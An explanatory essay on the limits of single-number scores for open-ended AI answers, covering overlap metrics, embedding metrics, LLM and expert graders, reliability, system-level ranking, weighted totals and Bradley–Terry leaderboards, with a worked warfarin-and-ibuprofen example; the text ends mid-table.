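# The limits of single scores for open-ended AI answers, and the costs of grading by experts

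## Open-ended answers and the ways to grade them

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers, buyers and regulators compare language models mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Scoring is easy when a question has one right answer. If a model is asked to multiply 17 by 23, a few lines of code can check whether its answer is 391. Multiple-choice questions work the same way, with a letter in place of the number. Programming tasks are almost as easy to score, since an evaluator can run the model's code against a set of tests and count the passes.

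Much of what people ask language models for has no such key. A summary of a report, advice about a medicine or a case for a policy can be worded well in many ways, and two good versions may make different points. An *open-ended answer* is an answer to a question that many differently worded or differently argued answers would satisfy. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten governmental members include the United States, Japan and the European Union, gives nearly the same definition in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It adds that such questions typically arise where objective grading criteria are hard to write down.

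*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) states the grading problem formally. Let *A* be the set of all correct answers to a question and *R* the model's response. Grading *R* means deciding whether *R* ∈ *A*. If *A* has only one member, a program can do this by comparing two strings of characters. But most questions worth asking have too many correct answers to list. The formula also assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, which is reasonable for a question about the capital of Wisconsin but much less so for an essay.

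Benchmark designers have still mostly relied on exact matching. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. About 46% of them included free-response questions, yet 81% relied at least partly on exact matching, and 41% used nothing else. Only 13% used human ratings.

### Borderline cases

Many questions fall somewhere in between. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) mention an olympiad-style problem whose answer key is (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞). A character-by-character comparison would reject the equivalent answer "all real numbers except −4". They had a language model compare the answers instead, and it agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 solutions. A question with many right answers can also be easy to grade. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a question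 that asks for a network containing a loop. There are infinitely many such networks, but a short program can check any one of them.

Even code, which seems easy to check, can be graded wrongly if the tests are flawed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks drawn from real software projects, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, so correct code failed. Others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete code passed.

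Even when code passes sound tests, whether it belongs in a project is an open-ended question. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI agents of 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests, for reasons ranging from poor style to a failure to fix the problem at all. That estimate allows for inconsistency in the maintainers' judgments, since they accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the same projects had already merged.

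Mathematical proofs are the most instructive case because they must meet one strict standard (every step must follow) but can do so in any number of ways. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten research problems with unpublished solutions, and two or three specialist referees read each of the 39 resulting proofs. One system solved a problem on stochastic differential equations by a route that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. A grader who only checked for resemblance to the human proof would have failed it. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, explicitly told its graders to give full credit to any logically complete proof, whatever approach it took.

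Checking only the final result does not solve this problem. Luong and colleagues point out that a correct final answer can rest on flawed reasoning, and that guessing an answer is often much easier than deriving it. They trusted a language model to compare short answers but used human experts for all their main results on proofs. AI systems now write many research-level proofs, and reading them is a burden in itself. In First Proof's third batch, released in October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the pass mark on seven of the ten problems, and a system called ProofCouncil reached it on nine. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an incorrect proof could score below zero there, while a blank page scored zero, so that the grade reflected the effort of reading a wrong proof.

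Mathematicians can also make a proof automatically checkable by writing it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each logical step. This guarantees only the formal statement, which may differ from the intended claim. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's last theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. If the formal version allows zero by mistake, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and a model can produce a certified proof that the theorem is false. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the intended claim, though this is a much smaller job than checking the whole proof, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) warns that when a model supplies a readable proof alongside the Lean version,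 the readable one may contain errors even though the theorem is true.

### The grading methods

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. An evaluator has two replies to grade and a *reference answer*, a model answer written in advance for comparison.

- **Reference answer:** "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin because it raises the risk of bleeding."
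- **Answer A:** "Avoid that combination, since together they make haemorrhage more likely."
- **Answer B:** "Do take ibuprofen with warfarin because it lowers the risk of bleeding."

Answer A is right and answer B is dangerous. *Does coprescribing nonsteroidal anti‐inflammatory drugs and oral anticoagulants increase the risk* compared 3,177 patients on anticoagulants such as warfarin with 3,177 similar patients also prescribed a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, and found that the rate of major bleeding was about 2.8 times as high in patients prescribed both. Yet B repeats the reference answer almost word for word, while A has no words in common with it.

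Evaluators have seven main tools for a case like this.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | An answer and a key | Right or wrong |
| Overlap metric | An answer and at least one reference answer | A number that rises with the words or phrases they share |
| Pointwise score | A question, one answer and a scale | A grade for that answer by itself |
| Pairwise comparison | A question and two answers | The better answer, or a tie |
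| Rubric | A question, an answer and a grader to apply the instructions | A level on a described scale, or a total of points |
| LLM grader | A prompt with the question and one or more answers, often a rubric, sometimes a reference answer | A score or a preference, with reasons on request |
| Expert grader | The same material, plus professional knowledge and time | A score or a preference, with reasons and marked errors |

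Some of these seven methods can be used together. Exact match and overlap metrics are calculations, while the other methods involve a judge, who may be a language model or a person. The judge can give pointwise scores or make pairwise comparisons, and a rubric lists what the judge should look for. For example, a physician who grades an answer from 1 to 5 under written instructions is an expert grader giving a pointwise score with a rubric.

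Exact match rejects a correct answer if its wording differs at all from the reference answer. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, gives the example of "Madison" and "The capital is Madison", which are equally correct but differ as strings. Overlap metrics are less strict because they count shared words or sequences of words. The best known are BLEU, developed for machine translation, and ROUGE, developed for summarisation.

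Reviewers often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one. A system's *win rate* is the share of these pairwise comparisons that it wins over many questions, with ties counted by a stated rule, such as half a win each. But a preference is only relative. Answer B would beat a reply that also told the patient to double the warfarin, yet still be dangerous. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) add that pairwise grading is of limited use when there is no second answer or the evaluator needs a finer scale.

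A rubric can be either a single scale with described levels or a list of criteria with points. Luong and colleagues gave their proof graders a single scale: 7 points for a complete and rigorous proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly incorrect proof with some relevant results, and 0 for a worthless one. Graders could also award the numbers in between. A list for the warfarin question might give two points for advising against the combination and one for naming bleeding as the reason. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the list form as a series of yes-or-no verdicts, which spares the grader from deciding how a 6 differs from a 7.

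An *LLM grader* (LLM stands for large language model) is also called an LLM-as-a-judge or autograder. In a typical prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the evaluator asks the model to rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and to write out its analysis before the number. Including a reference answer in the prompt makes grading easier, because a model grading an answer about warfarin then has to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing instead of relying on its own knowledge of pharmacology. Chandak and colleagues measured the difference on mathematics questions, using a scale of agreement with the true grades where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The model DeepSeek v3 scored 0.72 without the reference answers and 0.98 with them. The advantage presumably shrinks as questions become more open, since one reference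 answer then covers less of what a good reply could contain.

An *expert grader* is a person with professional knowledge of the field who judges the answers. Experts often write the questions too. An *expert-written prompt suite* is a set of test tasks written by experts, with answers meant for experts to judge. Experts can give more than a score. Those in *QEDBENCH* also supplied a written justification and a copy of the proof with the errors marked.

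### Reliability and validity

An evaluator needs two ideas from educational testing to choose among these methods. *Reliability* is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. *Issues of Reliability and Validity* (Clayton, 1989) explains it with a thought experiment in which a person takes a test, forgets everything on it and takes it again. If the two scores match, the test is reliable. *Validity* is how well a measurement captures the quality it is meant to capture.

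A spelling test shows how a measure can be reliable without being valid. *Validity and Reliability* (2022), a teaching module from the Iowa Measurement Research Foundation, prints a typical item for sixth-grade pupils, who must pick the misspelled word from "diamond", "model", "tribe" and "anxous", or say that there is none. With 38 such items and a fixed key, a pupil may well get nearly the same score on Monday and on Friday. Clayton reports that most major achievement tests exceed 0.9 on a reliability scale from 0 to 1. But a pupil who can spot that "anxous" is wrong may be unable to write "anxious" from dictation. Clayton objects that this sort of test measures the recognition of spelling, yet schools use it to measure the ability to spell.

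The IMRF module rates the test more favorably, as probably a good one. The two views are easier to reconcile than they look, because validity depends on how a score is used, not on the test alone. Shepard (2016) quotes the American professional standards, which describe validity as how well evidence and theory support a given reading of the scores for a given purpose. The same 38 items could, for example, work well for choosing proofreaders but badly for choosing people to take dictation.

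Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the answer options of multiple-choice language-model benchmarks, with the questions removed. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, it picked the right answer 41% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. A model that sees the question may not rely on clues in the options. But picking an answer from a list is a different skill from producing one, which is what a model has to do when a user asks about warfarin.

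When people do the grading, *inter-rater agreement*, the extent to which different graders give the same answer the same grade, is only part of reliability. Two physicians might agree on every answer in a set of ten questions, even though another ten questions would have ranked the models differently. The IMRF module warns researchers against letting high agreement between graders make up for unreliable scores.

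An overlap metric avoids these problems with graders. It gives answer B the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, but the score may have very little to do with whether the advice is safe. The International Network's guidance describes how evaluators who decide to automate grading drift towards measuring whatever a machine can score. The alternative is to have specialists read the answers, which Dev and colleagues call the gold standard but also expensive and slow. For *QEDBENCH*, 48 experts worked for more than a thousand hours in total, and when two of them disagreed about a proof, a third had to decide.

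## Scores that compare an answer with a reference text

BLEU and ROUGE were developed for translation and summarisation, where a source text determines most of what a good output should contain. A few reference texts can therefore cover a fair share of the acceptable outputs. Open-ended questions usually have no such source text, and the metrics have done worst on them.

### How the metrics work

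The metrics rest on two fractions. *Precision* is the share of an answer that also occurs in the reference, and *recall* is the share of the reference that also occurs in the answer. A program can compute both for single words or for *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words:

- *pₙ* = shared n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the answer
- *rₙ* = shared n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the reference

BLEU, which dates from 2002, scores machine translations by precision. Its usual form combines the precision for single words, pairs, triples and runs of four:

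BLEU = BP × (*p₁* × *p₂* × *p₃* × *p₄*)^(1/4)

With precision alone, a system could get a perfect score by outputting a single word that is likely to be in the reference. The brevity penalty, BP, prevents this. It equals 1 if the translation is longer than the reference, and exp(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise, where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* the length of the translation. Each n-gram in the reference can also match only once, so a system gains nothing by repeating a word. BLEU is meant for a whole test set, and the program adds up the matches over all sentences before computing precision.

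*ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of metrics for summaries. The metrics were originally based on recall because leaving out an important point is a typical fault in summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between, and divides its length by the length of the reference. Many researchers now report ROUGE as an F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which combines precision *P* and recall *R* and is high only if both are high.

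In the warfarin example, the reference is the 13-word sentence "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin because it raises the risk of bleeding". Answer B drops "not" and changes "raises" to "lowers", so 11 of its 12 words match the reference. None of Answer A's ten words match.

| | Answer A (correct) | Answer B (dangerous) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, single words | 0/10 = 0 | 11/12 = 0.92 |
| Recall, single words | 0/13 = 0 | 11/13 = 0.85 |
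| ROUGE-1 (F1) | 0 | 22/25 = 0.88 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0 | 0.88 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.60 |

Answer B gets a high BLEU score for advice that could kill someone, though the score is lower than its ROUGE score because each changed word breaks several longer runs of words. Only 8 of the 11 word pairs in B match the reference, along with 6 of the 10 triples and 4 of the 9 runs of four.

Extra length can also lower a good answer's score. Suppose a third answer repeats the reference word for word and adds 26 words about safer painkillers. Its recall is perfect, but its precision falls to 13/39 and its F1 to 0.50. The most helpful of the three answers would then score well below the dangerous one.

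### What embeddings repair

Counting exact words is a poor way to recognise a paraphrase. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". The paper's metric, also called BERTScore, measures how similar words are instead of counting exact matches. Zhang and colleagues proposed it for generated text in general and tested it on translations and image captions.

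BERTScore relies on *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a language model (originally one called BERT) computes for each word in its sentence. Words with similar uses tend to get similar lists. The metric compares two words by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Each word in one text is paired with whichever word in the other text is most similar, and BERTScore averages the results. If *x* is the reference, *y* the answer and |*x*| the number of words in *x*, then

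- *R* = (1/|*x*|) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*xᵢ*, *yⱼ*)
- *P* = (1/|*y*|) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(*xᵢ*, *yⱼ*)

and the final score is usually their F1. Answer A now gets credit, because "haemorrhage" is close to "bleeding" and "avoid" has something in common with "do not take".

Answer B still scores well because the score averages over words. If its 11 shared words match perfectly, "raises" pairs with "lowers", which probably has a similar embedding, since people use the two verbs in much the same sentences. "Not" has no good match, but even if its best similarity were zero, recall would drop by only 1/13, or about 0.08. In a reference of 300 words, the same omission would lower recall by 1/300. The missing word would not lower precision, which is calculated only over words in the answer.

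In practice the loss may be somewhat larger. BERT computes each embedding from the whole sentence, so the embedding of "take" changes a little when it follows "not". Zhang and colleagues tested their metric on sentence pairs designed to produce misleading word-overlap scores, and it performed better than the older metrics. Their option to give rare words more weight is unlikely to help here, since "not" is one of the most common words in English.

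### Early tests on long answers

ROUGE became the standard metric for long answers before anyone had properly checked it on them. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) did so in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*. They built a question-answering system and tested it on ELI5, a collection of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", such as how jellyfish manage without a brain. The system ranked first on a public leaderboard that used ROUGE-L, and the researchers then examined how well that score measured the quality of its answers.

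They first scored answers that no reader would accept, including the question itself copied five times and a human answer to a different, randomly chosen question. They also scored the longest human answer to each question against the other human answers, usually about a dozen. The results for 1,507 questions, on a scale from 0 to 100, were as follows.

| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier system that looks up documents | 16.1 |
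| Human answer to a random other question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another earlier system | 18.5 |
| The question copied five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| The new system | 24.4 |

So a program that repeated the question would have scored higher than two serious systems, and the new system scored higher than the people it was supposed to imitate. Readers, however, preferred the human answer in 68% of 203 comparisons and the system's answer in 14%, and the rest were ties. In interviews, they said that both answers were often fluent but that one of them eventually went off topic. For example, the system's answer on why most boats are white runs out of reasons and then includes the phrase "those are the ones I know of" twice.

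The comparison with human answers is a little unfair to the humans. Reddit users can read earlier replies before they write and may deliberately add something different, which lowers the overlap between good answers. But this cannot explain the score of the copied question. Krishna and colleagues attribute much of the problem to length, since longer outputs got higher ROUGE-L scores and the system wrote long answers. They also replaced the documents the system had retrieved with random Wikipedia passages. Its score fell only from 24.4 to 24.2, and readers had no clear preference between the two versions.

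The readers in that study were mostly computer science students, who often knew little about the subjects they were judging. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired specialists in seven fields, including biology, law and history. The specialists compared pairs of answers to the same question and chose the better one, making 260 judgements on 140 pairs. Each pair contained either two human answers or a human answer and one from the language model GPT-3.

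The researchers then measured how often each of 12 automatic metrics picked the same answer as the specialist. Random guessing would match the specialist half the time, and two specialists agreed about 80% of the time. ROUGE matched the specialist in 58% of cases and BERTScore in 57%, while always choosing the longer answer matched in 68%.

The figures for ROUGE and BERTScore are each based on about 110 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so neither is clearly better than a coin toss. The comparison with length is also slightly uneven. The researchers left the history questions out for ROUGE and BERTScore because they had no spare reference answer, but kept them for length. Specialists preferred the human answers most often on these questions, and those answers were unusually long.

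Xu and colleagues got a firmer result by applying the same test to a larger set of 419 pairs from the earlier ELI5 study, each with one human and one machine answer. ROUGE matched the readers' choice in 43% of pairs and BERTScore in 46%, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. Always choosing the human answer would have matched it in 81%.

The models in both studies are long out of date, but this way of scoring answers outlasted them. *LFQA-E* (2024), which tested 17 metrics on long answers and examined why the automatic ones fail, described ROUGE as widely adopted. According to *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025), most evaluations of long answers still relied on matching strings or n-grams.

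### Law exams and short stories

How well a metric works depends heavily on how much freedom the task allows. Two studies from 2026 cover tasks at opposite ends of that range.

German law exams leave little freedom in form. The candidate gets the facts of a case and writes an opinion that names the legal rule, defines its elements, applies them to the facts and states the result, in that order. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to such cases from people and from language models. For 15 of the cases, they selected three solutions each, one written by a person without AI, one by a person with AI and one by a model alone. Three graders marked each of the 45 solutions without knowing where it came from.

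The researchers compared the average of those three marks with several automatic scores, using the correlation coefficient *r*. This is 1 if two measures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The results were surprisingly good for counting words:

| Metric | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|
| METEOR (word matches, including stems and synonyms) | 0.72 |
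| BLEU | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.68 |
| Similarity of sentence embeddings | 0.32 |

BERTScore also did worse than the simpler metrics in a related test. On answers that language models wrote to the same 15 cases, its correlation with an LLM grader's grades was 0.48, compared with 0.69 for ROUGE.

Nagl and colleagues attribute this to the exam's style. Good solutions cite the same statutes and follow the same template, so they share much of their exact wording with the reference. Embeddings may even be a disadvantage in law, because "possession" and "ownership" have similar meanings in ordinary speech, but a candidate who confuses them has made a serious mistake.

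There are good reasons to be cautious about these correlations. Some agreement was to be expected because the graders marked against the same reference solutions that the metrics used. Part of the agreement also reflects length, since the correlations weakened but did not disappear when the researchers allowed for it. With 45 solutions, a correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.8. Even if 0.70 is exactly right, BLEU accounts for only about half the variation in the grades (0.70² = 0.49), which is too little to decide whether a particular candidate should pass.

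Short stories are much freer, and a reference story would be nearly useless for grading them because a story that closely resembled it would be unoriginal. Researchers who want to score creativity automatically have therefore mostly dropped the reference and measure properties of the text itself. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) tested seven such scores on 100 stories by people from a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five recent models. They had 115 readers rate the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, such as surprise and richness of detail.

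One of the seven, the Creativity Index, still involves a comparison, but with a huge collection of web text. For each length *L* from 5 to 12 words, a program calculates the share of a story's words that are not part of any phrase of at least *L* words found in that collection. The index is the sum of those eight shares, so a story that recycles stock phrases gets a low value.

The index had a correlation of 0.07 with readers' ratings of creativity and at most 0.11 with their ratings of any other quality. Most correlations for the other scores lay between −0.2 and 0.2. The highest was 0.29, between repetitive sentence structure and richness of detail. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, had a weak negative correlation with nearly every quality, so readers slightly preferred the more predictable stories.

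The readers' ratings probably explain some of the gap. Each story averaged only about 2.2 ratings, and noise in the ratings lowers every correlation. If ratings from a repeat survey with new readers correlated at 0.5 with the first set, even a perfect measure of creativity would be expected to correlate with the ratings at no more than √0.5, or about 0.71. The survey offered each story in both English and Italian, and 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers, so many may have judged a translation, while scores such as the Creativity Index depend on exact wording. However, the ratings would have to be very noisy to reduce a strong correlation to 0.07.

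### Ranking whole systems

The evidence so far mostly concerns single answers. But developers often want to know which of two systems is better on average, and a metric can score many answers wrongly and still rank the systems correctly if its errors cancel out.

Research on generated text has long distinguished between scoring whole systems and scoring single outputs. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) found that metrics could be reasonable indicators of a system's quality but were unreliable for single sentences. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) also found low correlations with human judgments for single sentences, and showed that how good a metric appears depends strongly on whether researchers report its results for systems or for sentences.

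In translation, average scores for whole systems can correlate very highly with human ratings. Zhang and colleagues compared the two for 16 German-to-English systems and found a correlation of 0.97 for BLEU and above 0.99 for BERTScore. For Turkish to English, with only five systems to compare, the correlations were 0.66 for BLEU and 0.50 for BERTScore.

The best defence of automatic metrics is that they can rank systems more accurately than people do. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, treat metrics and human grading as two ways of estimating the average grade a system would get from an unlimited number of human judgements. A sample of human grades is right on average but noisy. A metric is biased, so some of its error remains however many outputs it scores, but it has very little noise because running it on thousands of outputs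 costs almost nothing.

Some arithmetic shows how much the noise matters. Suppose two translation systems differ by δ points on a 100-point scale, graders judge *n* outputs from each, and single judgements have a standard deviation of σ. By the usual normal approximation, the chance that the worse system comes out ahead is

Φ(−δ / (σ√(2/*n*)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the 2019 round of WMT, a yearly translation competition, σ was 28.8. This gives the following chances of picking the wrong system.

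| True difference | 100 judgements per system | 600 judgements per system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 40% | 27% |
| 3 points | 23% | 4% |
| 10 points | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

The top five systems for Chinese into English that year were within three points of one another, so these are realistic cases. Better graders would help only to a limited extent. Wei and Jia's estimates for 2019 imply that about 55% of the variation came from inconsistent grading and the other 45% from real differences in quality between sentences. Because of those real differences, even a perfect grader would need at least 10,000 judgements to detect a one-point difference reliably.

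The researchers then compared metrics with human judgements on 1,324 pairs of translation systems. BLEU disagreed with the human ranking on 14% of the pairs and BERTScore on 10%. Repeating the human evaluation at the same size would have changed about 6.5% of the results. After correcting for chance, they calculated that BERTScore was as accurate as about 600 human judgements per system. An evaluator with only 200 judgements per system would, on average, have done better to use the metric. Something similar happened in the 2020 competition, where most metrics disagreed with the human graders about one pair of systems, and a second, more careful round of human grading agreed with the metrics.

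The defence depends on how many outputs the metric can average over, how biased it is, and how large the gap between the systems is. Getting many outputs is usually easy. When the gap is large, a modest bias cannot reverse the ranking, but a small number of human grades would also get the ranking right, so the metric saves money without being more accurate. The metric can beat human graders mainly when the gap is small, because noise in their grades is then most likely to change the ranking, but a bias in the metric can also easily reverse it.

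A metric can reliably rank two systems only if its errors do not favour one over the other. If it underrates both by five points, the ranking is unaffected. If it underrates only one by five points, it will rank that system lower whenever the system's true lead is less than five, and scoring more outputs will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Equal errors are plausible for two versions of the same model that write in the same style, but much less plausible for models from different companies, or for a model and a person.

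The advantage can disappear quickly, even for summaries. When Wei and Jia repeated their analysis on 136 pairs of summarisation systems, ROUGE disagreed with expert graders on 30% of the pairs and BERTScore on 33%. Nearly all of this disagreement was due to bias, and no metric came close to the experts, however few expert judgements the comparison used.

With long answers, the bias can be large enough to reverse an obvious difference. In the ELI5 study, which had about 1,500 questions, readers preferred the human answers by almost five to one, yet the machine's answers scored higher on ROUGE-L. The large number of outputs and the wide gap did not prevent this error, because the machine's long, repetitive style raised its ROUGE-L scores throughout.

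In a more recent example, the German law benchmark, Nagl and colleagues report average BLEU scores and answer lengths for 12 language models on 581 published exam cases. Ranking the models by BLEU gives almost the same order as ranking them by length. The two models with the shortest answers tie on BLEU, and only one neighbouring pair changes places, with average lengths that differ by 12 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the longest solutions and had the highest BLEU score, 0.081. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a little over half as much and scored 0.039. In the study's main ranking, which used an LLM grader, Gemini came first and Claude fourth. BLEU's brevity penalty is a likely cause, if the experts' reference solutions were longer than most of the models' answers.

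BERTScore did far better on the same exams, ranking the 12 models almost exactly as the main ranking did (rank correlation 0.97). Another reference-based metric mostly measured how much the models wrote. An evaluator could not have told from the scores alone which metric was reliable, and would have needed some trusted grades from each system to estimate or correct the bias.

Wei and Jia also assume that the human grades are right on average, which is questionable. Their translation grades came from researchers and online workers, who were asked how well a translation conveyed the meaning of the reference. Professional linguists notice different faults. In one later comparison that Wei and Jia cite, metrics agreed with the linguists more closely than the online workers did. This strengthens the case for metrics in translation, but it makes the workers' grades a doubtful standard for judging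 those metrics.

A perfect ranking of systems would not be enough for every purpose. A hospital choosing between two chatbots might only need to know which gives better advice on average. But to stop a particular bad answer from reaching a patient, it needs a score that is accurate for that answer.

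## What is lost when several qualities become one number

Overlap metrics fail largely because shared wording is a poor sign of quality. But even if a grader could measure each answer's accuracy, completeness and clarity perfectly, combining those grades into one score would require deciding how much completeness is worth a given loss of accuracy. That decision can change which answer scores highest.

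The argument against a single total runs as follows:

1. Answers to the same question differ in several qualities, and the answer that is better in one may be worse in another.
2. No fixed exchange rate between these qualities is right for all users.
3. A single total therefore ranks answers correctly only for users who share its weights.

### A worked reversal

Suppose the perfect grader gives two answers these grades out of 10:

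| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Answer B | 7 | 8 | 8 |

A patient who will act on the answer without checking it might give accuracy a weight of 0.6, and completeness and clarity 0.2 each. Answer A then gets 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 8.0, and B gets 7.4. A pharmacist drafting a leaflet, who will verify every fact, might instead give accuracy 0.3, completeness 0.5 and clarity 0.2. With the same grades, A now gets 6.8 and B gets 7.7, so B ranks first.

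Clarity doesn't affect the ranking here because both answers have the same grade for it. A's lead is 2 × (weight of accuracy) − 3 × (weight of completeness), so A wins for anyone who weights accuracy more than 1.5 times as heavily as completeness. The argument's conclusion is therefore a little too strong, because users with quite different weights can still agree on the ranking if their ratios of accuracy to completeness are all above 1.5 or all below it. If A had matched or beaten B on every quality, no set of positive weights could have put B ahead.

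Averaging over users does not settle which answer is better. If half of them think like the patient and half like the pharmacist, B has the higher average total, 7.55 to 7.4, but if the same people vote for the answer they prefer, the result is a tie.

The stated weights can also be misleading, because a quality's effect on the ranking depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its grades. Suppose nearly every answer gets an 8 or a 9 for accuracy, so those grades have a standard deviation of only 0.5, while completeness grades have a standard deviation of 2. With the patient's weights, accuracy contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and completeness contributes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Completeness then affects the ranking more, even though accuracy has three times its weight.

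A weighted average is most dangerous when a single error should disqualify an answer. Suppose a third answer makes ten statements about treating a headache while taking warfarin. Nine are correct, and the tenth recommends ibuprofen. A grader who measures accuracy by the share of correct statements would give it a 9 for accuracy. If it also gets 8 for completeness and 8 for clarity, its total is 8.6 with the patient's weights and 8.3 with the pharmacist's, higher than A and B in both cases.

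An evaluator can prevent this with a veto, such as a total of zero for any answer that contains a dangerous error. But the problem returns when the evaluator averages scores over a test set. If 99 answers score 8.6 and one gets a zero, the average is 8.51, which is still higher than that of a system whose answers are all safe and average 8.4. The evaluator therefore has to report the number of vetoed answers separately.

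### Whether the premises hold

The weights matter because good qualities do not always go together. A better model tends to be better at most things, but on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, one model led on accuracy and another on appearance. Improving one quality can also damage another. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) takes its title from one such case, in which making an agent more concise also made it less expert.

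*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much different faults count when people give a single overall score. One group of online workers checked 900 texts, most of them by language models, for ten kinds of error. A separate group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less. The workers were in effect giving refusals much more weight than factual errors, and few people would choose that weighting for medical advice.

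Those weights also depended on how the researchers asked for the scores. Workers who had just checked a text for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than the scores of workers who had not. The same person may therefore weigh qualities differently depending on the form they fill in.

People find it hard to judge one quality without being influenced by the others, which limits the obvious remedy of grading each quality separately. Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced an answer with one that the same model had written for a different question, so the replacement was irrelevant but no less accurate. Workers were told to judge facts regardless of the question, but they still marked more factual errors in the replacements than in the original answers. A low grade for accuracy may partly reflect something else the grader disliked about the answer.

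It is hard to decide how much one quality should count against another for a general chatbot, which might help a child with homework and a lawyer with a contract on the same day. The decision is easier for a narrow purpose. A law faculty can decide how many points to deduct for a missing statute, because the exam certifies one kind of competence. A hospital can do the same for advice about medicines. The total is then a fair measure for that purpose, though it may mislead anyone who uses it for another.

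### One strength number per system

Researchers need many judgements from the same people to find out how much people's priorities differ in practice. The best-known source is Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023. A visitor enters a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that ranking the models by win rate alone would ignore how strong their opponents were.

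Chatbot Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each system a single strength. If β is the strength, the probability that system X beats system Y is

P(X beats Y) = β_X / (β_X + β_Y)

A program gives each system a strength, choosing the values that make the recorded votes most probable. A system with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in three out of four comparisons. Leaderboards usually convert these strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%.

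With one number per system, results for some pairs determine the predictions for others. If X beats Y 60% of the time and Y beats Z 60% of the time, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so X should beat Z about 69% of the time. Real votes need not follow this rule. Suppose instead that Z beats X 60% of the time, with 100 comparisons for each pair:

| Pair | Votes | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
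| X against Y | 60 to 40 | 50 to 50 |
| Y against Z | 60 to 40 | 50 to 50 |
| Z against X | 60 to 40 | 50 to 50 |

The best-fitting strengths make each system's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Each system here won 60 comparisons against one opponent and 40 against the other, or 100 out of 200. Equal strengths give each system 50 + 50 = 100 expected wins, and no unequal strengths fit all three totals. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair. Every prediction is off by ten percentage points, and collecting more votes of the same kind would not reduce this error.

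A cycle like this can arise even if every user has perfectly consistent preferences. The following mix of users produces exactly these votes:

| Share of users | What they care about | Their ranking |
|---|---|---|
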